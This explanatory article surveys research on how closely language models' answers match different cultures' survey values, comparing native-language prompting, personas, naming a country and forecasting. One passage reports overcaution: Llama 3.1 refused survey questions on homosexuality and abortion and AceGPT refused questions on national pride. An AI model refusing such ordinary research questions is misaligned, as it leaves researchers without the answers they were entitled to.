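# Prompting language models in a culture's own language and with anthropological reasoning

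## What it means for a model to match a culture's values, and how this is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about values as well as facts. Since 2023, researchers have asked many models questions about values from international surveys and compared their answers with those of human respondents. Without further instruction, the models' answers tend to resemble those of people in a few rich, mostly Western countries. A model's cultural fidelity to a population is how closely its answers match that population's answers; many papers call this cultural alignment. Two techniques may raise it without retraining the model. Native-language prompting means writing the prompt, the text that the model receives, in the population's own language. Anthropological prompting means telling the model to reason as an ethnographer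 would before it answers.

The language of a question can change the result even when its content stays the same. One item in a widely used values questionnaire asks how far the respondent agrees that nobody should ever break an organisation's rules. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, put it to JEV, a model that the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 and that returns a probability for every answer option instead of writing text. They described the respondent as a Saudi or as an American, in pairs matched for age and sex, and asked in English and in Arabic. In English the simulated Saudis agreed more strongly than the simulated Americans, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. In Arabic the gap was 0.06. So the Saudis' own language almost erased the national difference here, the opposite of what one would hope for from native-language prompting. (The Arabic items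 came from a single official translation, and the effect may belong to its wording rather than to Arabic as such.)

Gaps of this size matter once a model acts on behalf of a community. Researchers already use models in place of survey respondents, and people ask models for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Venkata, 2026) scored 840 responses by three leading models to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. On average, the advice leaned further towards individualism than survey answers from those countries did. The difference was largest for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. Developers also use models as judges that grade the output of other models. *Jury Duty* (2026) traces how those grades feed into training signals and public leaderboards, so a judge's cultural lean can pass into the next generation of models. Judges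 are also more reliable for some communities than for others. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared model judges' scores for AI-made stories with ratings by community representatives. The judges' scores correlated with Hausa ratings at 0.67 to 0.80, but no judge showed a statistically significant correlation with AmaXhosa ratings.

### The surveys, and what stands for a culture

Researchers usually compare a model's answers with those in the World Values Survey (WVS), which interviews samples of the population in many countries, in repeated waves, about religion, family, politics, work and trust. Most studies of language models use wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,728 respondents in 64 countries. The final update to wave 7, in April 2024, added data for India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's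 *new dataset versions*. The WVS began its next wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026. A model tested in 2026 against wave 7 is therefore compared with answers that most respondents gave between four and nine years earlier.

The other common instrument is the Values Survey Module (VSM), which grew out of the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions with five-point scales, and its manual turns the average answers into six cultural dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The formula for uncertainty avoidance, for instance, is

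uncertainty avoidance = 40 × (m18 − m15) + 25 × (m21 − m24) + C

where m18 is the average answer to question 18, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. Question 24 is the item about never breaking rules. JEV's Saudi–American gap of 0.54 on that item adds 13.5 points to the gap on the whole dimension in English, and the gap of 0.06 adds 1.5 points in Arabic. The dimension as a whole showed a Saudi–American gap of 15.5 points in English and 5.2 in Arabic, so this one sentence more than accounts for the fall.

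Asseri and Asseri explain that nobody has published the values of the constant C behind Hofstede's country scores, so the distance between a model's score and a country's score has no fixed meaning. Only differences between two profiles on the same scale are meaningful, because the constant cancels. According to the VSM manual, scores are also comparable only between samples that match in everything except nationality, and a language model is not a matched sample of any population. The VSM is therefore better suited to testing whether a model's scores move in the right direction when the described respondent's nationality changes than to measuring how close they are to those of a country such as Saudi Arabia.

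Researchers normally use both instruments as if a country were a culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025), which uses both the WVS and the VSM, calls this a "gross simplification" but defends it as good enough for a broad overview. Native-language prompting also assumes that a language can stand for a culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly and describes its weaknesses. People write French in both Senegal and France, but France gets most of the attention. Egyptians sometimes give their opinions online in English, and in daily life they do not speak Modern Standard Arabic, the written standard that researchers usually use for prompts.

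The survey's fieldwork shows that languages and countries often don't correspond one to one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) list the languages of the wave 7 questionnaires in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. Arabic was used in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya and Morocco, and Spanish in much of Latin America, while India required six languages and Nigeria three. A model given a question in Arabic, with no other context, cannot tell whether it concerns Jordan or Morocco. Using language to stand for country is much more reasonable when a language is spoken mostly in one country, as Japanese is.

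### What a prompt can vary

Cultural framing names a population in the prompt, which native-language prompting may not do. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested two kinds of cultural framing. In one, the user mentions a nationality ("I am from Egypt") without asking the model to act on it. In the other, the user asks the model to answer as someone of that nationality ("Answer as if you are from Egypt").

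A persona describes one survey respondent. A typical one from AlKhamissi and colleagues is a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The World Values Survey records these traits for each person interviewed, so a researcher can compare the model's answer with that of the real respondent instead of with a national average.

Third-person forecasting replaces role-play with prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues used the question "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" A model might do well at this and still give quite different answers when a user from Egypt asks for the model's own view. An anthropological prompt lists seven ideas from anthropology, gives a persona, and asks for a paragraph of reasoning before the model picks an option.

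Experiments often combine these elements, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. An Arabic prompt with an Egyptian persona already names the country, so any gain over the same prompt in English is in addition to the effect of cultural framing. "The language of the prompt" can also mean either the language of the questions or that of the instructions and the description of the respondent. Asseri and Asseri separated the two by pairing English descriptions with Arabic questions, and the reverse. They measured the share of the Saudi–American difference in Hofstede's scores that JEV reproduced along the direction of that difference. Arabic questions lowered that share by 29.5 percentage points, while Arabic instructions and descriptions lowered it by 3.9 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

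### Scoring one answer, and scoring a change

Where a study pairs each persona with a real respondent, the simplest measure is the hard score: 1 if the model picks the same option as the respondent, 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions and personas. The soft score gives partial credit for near misses on questions whose options have an order. AlKhamissi and colleagues define it through an error:

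error = |model's option − respondent's option| ÷ (number of options − 1)

soft score = 1 − error

Suppose a question offers four options, from "very important" (1) to "not at all important" (4), and the respondent chose 1 while the model chose 3. The answers are two steps apart on a scale three steps long, so the error is 2/3 and the soft score is 1/3. The hard score is 0 because the answers differ. If the options have no order, or the respondent said "don't know", the soft score is also 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

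A soft score can be high even when a model matches respondents poorly. If respondents spread evenly over four ordered options, a model that guesses at random earns a soft score of about 0.58 and a hard score of 0.25. A model that always picks option 2 earns the same hard score but a soft score of 0.67, because option 2 is at most two options away from any respondent's answer. This matters in practice because Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that their ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics. A soft score therefore needs to be reported with a hard score, and the difference between two prompts' scores is more informative than either score alone.

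For such differences Wedgwood and colleagues use directional alignment. They do not compare the model with one person. They compare it with the whole distribution of answers in a population, for example 62% choosing one option and 38% another. For ordered questions the gap between the two is the average distance, as a fraction of the scale, by which people's answers would have to move to coincide with the model's; unordered questions count only the share of people who chose something else. The baseline gap is the gap for the model's plain English answer, with no country mentioned. The response gap is the gap under the prompt on trial. Then

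directional alignment = baseline gap − response gap

With third-person forecasting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a baseline gap of 0.343 and a response gap of 0.270, averaged over 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of language and country. Its directional alignment was therefore 0.073, so the prompt closed about a fifth of the original gap. A prompt can also change many of a model's answers without bringing them closer to people's. When only the language changed, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.137 on average, but its directional alignment was −0.005. Its answers ended up very slightly further from those of the people interviewed in that language than its English answers had been.

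The gap usually cannot reach zero, because the model gives a single answer to a question on which people disagree. If half of a country chooses option 1 and half chooses option 4, any single answer leaves a gap of 0.5. Part of the gap that remains after prompting therefore comes from disagreement among the people surveyed, and changing the prompt cannot remove that part.

### The default that the techniques try to correct

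*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known description of models' default values. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes according to ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues calculated positions for 107 countries and territories from the WVS and its European counterpart. They then asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the same ten questions in English, telling each to respond as an average human being, and placed the answers on the map.

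GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra. It was furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, and 5.14 units from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, though they differed more on the traditional-to-secular axis. Tao and colleagues worried that an email drafted with GPT may convey more trust in strangers, or more support for gender equality, than its sender meant to express.

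Newer models still lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese origin. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the Chinese models, fell in its self-expressive half. The other two could not be placed because Llama 3.1 refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused questions about national pride.

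Their replication also shows that a model's exact position on the map is not very reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved by 2.4 map units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study, while another hardly moved. The results therefore seem to support conclusions about which half of the map a model falls in, but not about which country it is nearest. They prompted only in English, and apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6 most of their models were small or some years old.

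"Western" is a loose label for the models' default values. Across 63 questions in eleven languages, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the models they tested leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the developer was based. The models' answers were progressive on social tolerance and otherwise neutral. Models also tend towards compression, meaning they estimate smaller differences between societies than surveys measure, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports from a comparison with 90 societies.

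Tao and colleagues listed the English wording of their prompts as a possible cause of the lean, along with the training text and the developers' values. If English were the main cause, asking in another language should shift the model's default answers. Asseri and Asseri tested this for JEV by asking the VSM questions in English and Arabic without describing a respondent. On a scale where 0 is the position of the model's own American personas and 1 is that of its Saudi personas, the default was 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

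## The first experiments with prompts in the local language

People write about religion, family and work in their own language. A model that learns from Greek text might therefore pick up values that are common in Greece, and a question in Greek might bring them out. Before ChatGPT existed, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested this idea in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*. They used mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three models from 2018 to 2020 that learned from text in about 100 languages. These models can predict a word missing from a sentence, but they cannot hold a conversation.

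Arora and colleagues therefore turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". They scored each sentence by comparing two words that could fill the gap:

score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the word. They did this for the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module and more than 200 from the World Values Survey, in 13 languages whose speakers live mostly in one country or region, among them Romanian, Urdu, Tagalog and Korean.

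The answers varied with the language. On the WVS questions, between 42% and 51% of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But these differences did not match those between real respondents in the countries. Arora and colleagues ranked the 13 countries by each model's scores and by the survey's, and correlated the two rankings for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and for eleven groups of WVS questions. The 51 correlations across three models ranged from −0.44 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant.

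With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to count as significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. But other results also suggest that the models had learned little about national values. mBERT and XLM both learned from Wikipedia, yet their rankings of the countries on individualism correlated at −0.14. Bad translation probably doesn't explain this, since native speakers of six of the languages rated a sample of the translated sentences at 4.73 out of 5 for meaning. When Arora and colleagues scored the models using only the probability of the negative word, such as "unimportant", 4 of the 18 correlations with Hofstede's dimensions became significant, but none did when they used only the positive word.

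### ChatGPT and translated opinion polls

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, asked the ChatGPT of early 2023 Hofstede's 24 questions about an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person, in English and then in that person's language. Some answers changed a good deal. In English, ChatGPT rated time for personal life "of utmost importance" to an average Japanese person, but in Japanese it chose the middle of the scale. Its rating of interesting work for an average Chinese person changed in the same way.

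To see whether such changes were improvements, Cao and colleagues computed the six cultural dimensions from ChatGPT's answers and correlated them with Hofstede's scores for the country. They also tried a second English wording, which replaced "For an average Chinese" with "In the Chinese culture setting".

| Country | English, first wording | English, second wording | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
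| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

In all four countries, the local language gave the highest correlation. This is the best support that native-language prompting received in 2023, but it is weak, because each correlation is based on six numbers and none in the table is statistically significant. The second English wording also raised the correlation for China by 1.09, nearly as much as the 1.31 gained by switching to Chinese. Differences between languages mean little if a small change in the English wording can have that much effect.

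Cao and colleagues also set all the unpublished constants in Hofstede's formulas to zero. This is a problem because the correlation depends on how the six dimensions rank within a country. A different constant for masculinity, for example, could move that dimension past several others even if ChatGPT's answers stayed the same. The clearest finding for Japan is that switching languages can change answers without bringing them much closer to people's. ChatGPT gave the same answer in English and Japanese to 42% of the questions, compared with 71% for the two English wordings, but the correlation with Hofstede's scores rose only from −0.06 to 0.14.

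A much larger set of questions gave a less encouraging result. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested one of its chat models on 2,556 questions (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*). Of these, 353 came from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international opinion polls. The researchers compared the probability the model gave each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose it. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The similarity equals 1 when the model's probabilities match the country's percentages exactly. Unlike the soft score, it ignores the order of the options.

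The model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among the researchers checked the translations. Asking the questions in these languages did not make the model's answers more like those of the people who speak them. Its answers to the Russian questions were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. In Turkey, 57% of respondents thought that the government should be able to prevent statements that call for violent protests. Asked about this in Turkish, the model chose the opposite answer and argued that freedom of expression is a basic human right.

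Third-person forecasting did better. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model in English how someone from Turkey would answer the same question, it chose the majority's option. Across all the questions, naming a country made the model's answers most similar to that country's. But the model also exaggerated how common some views were. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about Russians, and it justified the second answer with a general remark about conservative Russian values.

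These three experiments seem to conflict partly because they tested different things. Arora and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues changed the language without naming a country, and found that this did not reliably move the models' answers towards those of people in the corresponding country. Cao and colleagues named the country in both languages, so their results are at most evidence of what the local language adds once the prompt has specified whose values to describe.

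### Matched Egyptians and Americans

All three of these experiments compared models with a national average or distribution, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared them with individual people. From the 1,200 Egyptians and 2,596 Americans in wave 7 of the WVS, they kept 303 of each, so that every Egyptian had an American counterpart of the same sex, age, education, social class and marital status. They made each person into a persona, so their experiment, like that of Cao and colleagues, measured what language adds to cultural framing.

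They chose 30 WVS questions, on seven themes, that cultures might answer differently. They did not have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write four versions of each question from a short description. A translation program put these into Modern Standard Arabic, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each model answered each version five times, and they used the most frequent answer. For one country and one language, this makes 303 × 30 × 4 × 5 = 181,800 answers per model.

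That number makes the experiment look more precise than it is, because all the results depend on the same 30 questions, and some of ChatGPT's versions are strange. The WVS asks people which groups they would not like to have as neighbours, but one of ChatGPT's versions asks how important it is to have immigrants as neighbours. Another asks whether the respondent is "uncertain" that immigration increases crime. In both languages, the model is therefore answering slightly different questions from the ones the Egyptians and Americans answered.

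Before scoring, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed every case in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer to a question. In the cases that remain, a model that ignores the persona's country can match at most one of the two people. The scores therefore measure how well a model tells Egyptians from Americans, as well as how well it knows either. They are percentages, with the soft score first and the hard score second:

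| Model | Egyptians, asked in English | Egyptians, asked in Arabic | Americans, asked in English | Americans, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 / 23.42 | 50.15 / 28.56 | 65.95 / 40.22 | 63.77 / 38.36 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 / 28.83 | 49.49 / 30.60 | 54.55 / 29.94 | 51.12 / 25.45 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 / 25.61 | 44.67 / 23.34 | 63.90 / 37.40 | 62.29 / 36.03 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 / 28.75 | 46.69 / 27.10 | 53.20 / 28.30 | 57.75 / 34.51 |

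The experiments used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The other three were open models with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta trained LLaMA-2-Chat mostly on English text, and AceGPT is LLaMA 2 with further training in Arabic. mT0-XXL was trained on the most balanced mix of languages. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores reflect how native-language prompting worked in 2023 and early 2024.

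As hoped, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT matched Americans better in English and Egyptians better in Arabic, which raised their soft scores on the Egyptian survey by 3.07 and 3.34 points. With LLaMA-2-Chat, Arabic lowered the match with Egyptians by 3.28 points, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to the lack of Arabic in its training text. The results for mT0-XXL are harder to interpret. Arabic raised its soft score on the Egyptian survey by 1.53 points but lowered its hard score by 1.65, and it improved the match with Americans by 4.55. AlKhamissi and colleagues point to the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of a model of fixed size to get worse at each language as it covers more of them. This could explain why mT0-XXL matched Americans poorly in English, but hardly why it matched them better in Arabic.

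Even where Arabic prompts helped, the gain was less than a fifth of the gap between the two countries. Averaged over both languages, GPT-3.5 scored 64.86 on Americans and 48.61 on Egyptians, a gap of 16.25 points. When the model was prompted in each country's own language, the gap was still 15.80 points.

The Egyptian scores are also low in absolute terms. The hard scores, all between 23 and 31, are not far from the 25 that random guessing earns on four-point questions, though AlKhamissi and colleagues do not give a chance score for their mixture of questions. They also print no margins of error with these scores, so it is hard to know how meaningful a difference of one or two points is.

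### Themes and social groups

GPT-3.5's improvement on the Egyptian survey came from the questions on social values, political interest and security, which make up three of the seven themes and 14 of the 30 questions. Arabic produced no comparable gain on religion, where one might expect Arabic text to be most informative, though only two questions covered it. On the American survey, the two languages gave similar results on every theme except migration, where English did slightly better.

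AlKhamissi and colleagues expected the models to do worse on people who have little presence online, such as a working-class resident of Aswan in southern Egypt. The results broadly agree. Averaged over the four models, both languages and both countries, the soft score rose with the persona's social class and education. It was also higher for men than for women, and for older people than for younger ones, which is more surprising if online presence explains the differences.

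Some of these groups were very small. Only 7 of the 303 personas in each country had a low level of education, and only 6 were under 20. This is partly because the matching kept only Egyptians who had an American counterpart, and they may not resemble Egypt's population. The averages also combine the two countries and languages, so they don't show whether Arabic prompts help with poorer Egyptians in particular.

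### When the shared answers count again

An appendix to the paper repeats the scoring with the excluded cases restored. This matters in practice because a model that serves Egyptians has to get their views right whether or not Americans share them. The table shows how much each model's match with Egyptians changes when the prompt is in Arabic instead of English, again as soft and hard scores.

| Model | Only cases where the pair disagreed | All cases |
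|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +3.07 / +5.14 | +0.76 / +2.75 |
| AceGPT-Chat | +3.34 / +1.77 | +3.16 / +1.81 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | −3.28 / −2.27 | −3.95 / −3.49 |
| mT0-XXL | +1.53 / −1.65 | −0.71 / −2.70 |

GPT-3.5's gain on the soft score falls by three quarters, so Arabic must have helped much less, or done harm, on the questions where the Egyptian and the American agreed. Its gain on the hard score falls less. Arabic did therefore produce more exact matches, but some of the answers that still missed must have been further off. For mT0-XXL, Arabic now lowers both scores. AceGPT's gain barely changes, and it is the only one of the four models whose improvement does not depend much on the choice of cases.

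With all cases included, prompting in Arabic clearly helped one model, helped another mainly on exact matches, and made two worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe this trend as similar to the one in the filtered data. That is fair for the direction of the effect in GPT-3.5, AceGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat, but the headline gain of three points for GPT-3.5 comes from the filtered questions, which they selected because Egyptians and Americans answered them differently.

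### What Arabic training changed

LLaMA-2-Chat and AceGPT-Chat are the same size and were built from the same base model, but Arabic prompts had opposite effects on them. Comparing the two is a natural way to test whether more Arabic in training brings a model's answers closer to those of Egyptians. With Arabic prompts, AceGPT-Chat beat LLaMA-2-Chat on the Egyptian survey by 4.82 points on the soft score and 7.26 on the hard score. With English prompts, its hard score was 3.22 points higher than LLaMA-2-Chat's, but its soft score was 1.80 points lower.

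AceGPT also matched Americans much less well than LLaMA-2-Chat did. Averaged over the two languages, its soft score was 10.27 points lower for Americans and only 1.51 points higher for Egyptians. The gap between the countries therefore shrank from 16.79 points to 5.01 mostly because the score for Americans fell. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture as it adapted to Arabic. Its answers may also have become less consistent in general. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how often it gave the same answer to the four versions of a question. LLaMA-2-Chat scored 79 in English and 74 in Arabic, while AceGPT scored 62 and 67. A model whose answers depend more on phrasing will match any group less well, regardless of its knowledge of that group.

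The comparison does show that after further training in Arabic, prompting in Arabic can improve the match instead of harming it, but we cannot tell which part of the training made the difference. According to *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, 2023), the developers continued the model's general training on Arabic texts, then tuned it on Arabic instructions and on answers that GPT-4 had written in Arabic. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, with a reward model that they had made sensitive to local culture and values. AceGPT may have learned about Egyptian life from the Arabic texts, just become better at understanding Arabic instructions, or acquired certain values directly from the rewards.

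It is also unclear which version of LLaMA 2 AceGPT was built from. AlKhamissi and colleagues state that it was LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned for conversation. The model card for a later version, FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT v1.5 13B*, describes the family only as based on LLaMA 2. If AceGPT's developers started from the version without Meta's conversational tuning, AceGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat also differ in that tuning. A model trained only on Arabic would have been another useful comparison, but the ones AlKhamissi and colleagues found could not follow the survey instructions.

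A more recent experiment does separate Arabic text from cultural tuning, with a different measure of success. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 prompts on subjects where Arab and Western norms differ. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, and the researchers trained a scoring model on these ratings to judge further answers. For models left out of its training, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.74.

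The experiment used Fanar-1, which its developers made by training Google's Gemma2-9B further on Arabic. With its own instruction tuning, which includes Arab cultural norms, Fanar-1 scored 3.35. Altinisik and colleagues then took the versions of Fanar-1 and Gemma2-9B without instruction tuning and tuned both on the same Arabic translation of a general-purpose set of conversations, with no specifically Arab content. Fanar-1 scored 2.69 and Gemma2-9B 2.63. The extra Arabic text therefore added only 0.06 points, while replacing Fanar-1's own tuning lowered its score by 0.66. Not all of that drop concerns culture, because Gemma2-9B also scored 0.28 lower with the general-purpose conversations than with Google's tuning. The result still makes it more likely that AceGPT's advantage on Egyptians came from its later tuning than from its earlier training on Arabic texts, although agreement with survey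 answers differs from appropriateness to Arab readers.

Altinisik and colleagues also asked the 1,623 questions in English. The scores fell for five of the six models, including Gemini 3.1, from 3.92 to 3.26, and GPT-5, from 3.62 to 3.18. Only Qwen3-30B, whose Arabic was weak, improved. The scoring model works in Arabic, so a program first translated the English answers. This may have lowered their scores, although a check by human readers suggested that the translations kept what mattered for the score. The drop is large for models that handle Arabic well, and larger relative to the scale than GPT-3.5's gain of three points in a hundred. One likely reason is that these prompts contained no persona. Without other information about the person asking, Arabic is a strong hint that the answer is for an Arab reader, whereas GPT-3.5's prompt already gave it the persona of a man from Fayoum.

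## Local language against naming the country: tests on later models

A developer who wants answers that suit Turkey can translate the prompt into Turkish, or leave it in English and add the word "Turkish". The second option takes almost no effort. Testing whether translation is worth the extra effort requires prompts in English and in the local language, each with and without the country's name. Arora et al., Cao et al., Durmus et al. and AlKhamissi et al. each left out at least one of these four combinations.

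*LLMs and Cultural Values*, a 2025 preprint published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, comes closer to the full comparison. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn paired eleven countries with one language each: Brazil, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all 24 questions of the Values Survey Module and 39 from the World Values Survey. They used the surveys' official translations where these existed, and native speakers corrected the other translations.

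Each question came in four versions. The first was the question alone, in the local language. The second, also in the local language, asked the model to answer from the perspective of a human. The other two asked for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person, once in Turkish and once in English. Running every prompt twelve times produced 332,640 answers.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn dropped the plain version from most of their analysis because the models kept switching between answering as a person and as an AI. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 replied either "very important" or "not at all important", and explained the second answer by saying that an AI needs no leisure. Most earlier experiments with local languages had used plain prompts, so some of the differences they found between languages may only reflect how often a model answered as an AI.

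### A nationality in English

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn scored the other three versions by correlating, for each of Hofstede's dimensions, the models' scores for the eleven countries with the scores of the people there. The unpublished constants don't affect these correlations, as they do those of Cao and colleagues, because adding the same number to every country's score leaves a correlation unchanged. The table gives the average correlation over the ten models for four of the six dimensions.

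| Dimension | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Over all six dimensions, the local language alone gave an average correlation of 0.10, and adding the nationality raised this to 0.28. English with a nationality did better still in every row of the table. For power distance, at least eight of the ten models reached a correlation of 0.46 in English, but only two did when the same request was in the local language. With eleven countries, a single correlation must reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so the results for individualism and indulgence are the ones to rely on.

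The advantage of English on individualism comes largely from two models. Mistral Large scored 0.74 in English and −0.07 in the local languages, and Alibaba's Qwen model fell from 0.84 to 0.14. The other eight averaged 0.78 in English and 0.73 in the local languages. On indulgence, by contrast, all ten models did better in English.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn draw a milder conclusion from the two surveys together, that naming the culture improves the match more than using its language does, and that doing both is no better than naming the culture in English. They had not expected this, and it is especially surprising for the World Values Survey, because interviewers ask its questions in the local language and the official translations sometimes narrow the meaning. The English question is about "having casual sex", while the Arabic one is about sex outside a formal marital relationship. A model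 prompted in Arabic therefore gets the question that Egyptians would hear, which should have given the local-language prompts an advantage.

The models did respond to the language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured how much the answers to each question varied from country to country, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. On the VSM questions, this averaged 0.21 when only the language changed, and 0.15 when the prompts stayed in English and only the nationality changed. Changing the language thus moved the answers more, but in directions that had little to do with the differences between people in those countries. On three of the 24 questions, the answers varied more than three times as much between languages as between nationalities. The models may have been reacting to the wording of a translation or of the answer scale.

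Naming a nationality can lead a model to answer in stereotypes. When asked to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described organising bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". The correlations don't show this problem, because a model that gives stereotyped answers can still rank countries correctly on individualism.

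For one country, all four prompts exist. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave the VSM to six models in English and in Chinese, with no country, with the United States and with China in the instructions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek-V3. Each filled in the questionnaire twenty times under each condition, to imitate the smallest sample that Hofstede's manual allows. Luther and Brown then added up the distances between the model's six scores and the country's. Divided by the number of models and dimensions, their totals for China give these average distances, on a scale from 0 to 100:

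| Prompt | No country named | China named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| Chinese | 31.8 | 29.4 |

Switching to Chinese improved the match when the prompt named no country, but made it slightly worse when the prompt named China. Naming China reduced the distance by 11.2 points in English but only 2.4 in Chinese. Combining the two techniques was therefore less effective than naming China in an English prompt.

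The models varied a good deal around these averages. Luther and Brown call a match strong if the average distance is 15 points or less. Only GPT-4.1, prompted in Chinese with no country named, met this standard for China. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China whatever the prompt, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company. GPT-5 never came within an average of 20 points of China. Even the best average for China, 26.3, was worse than the worst for the United States, 24.1, which came from prompts in Chinese with no country named.

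These distances are less reliable than Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's correlations. Luther and Brown had to choose the constants in Hofstede's formulas, and picked values that moved the models' scores into the range from 0 to 100. Other constants would change the distances and possibly the order of the prompts. Luther and Brown also set the models to produce unusually random answers, to get the variety one expects in a population. Their result is easier to believe because it agrees with a study that covered eleven countries and used a different score.

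### Asking for a prediction

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked models to take a perspective, while Wedgwood and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better if it only has to predict what someone else would say. Wedgwood's team measured directional alignment, which is how much closer a prompt brings a model to a population's answers than its answer to a plain English prompt. They tested four newer models on 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada.

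| Model | Local language only | User mentions the country | Model plays a person from there | Third-person forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Of the four models, only Gemini improved when prompted in the local language alone, and only slightly. Qwen's answers were about a tenth further from those of people interviewed in that language than its English answers were. Native-language prompting cannot help in countries such as Kenya, where Wedgwood and colleagues used the survey's English-language interviews, because the English prompt is already the baseline. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* had the same problem with Nigeria, where English is the official language and was also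 the language of the test.

All the prompts that named a country were also in the local language, so the difference between the first and third columns is roughly what naming the country added. It ranges from 0.029 to 0.054 depending on the model. This estimate is rough because the language-only answers were compared with everyone interviewed in a given language, such as Arabic, while the other answers were compared with speakers of that language in one country. Switching from role-play to prediction added another 0.042 for GPT-5.4, about 0.015 for Gemini and Qwen, and nothing for Claude.

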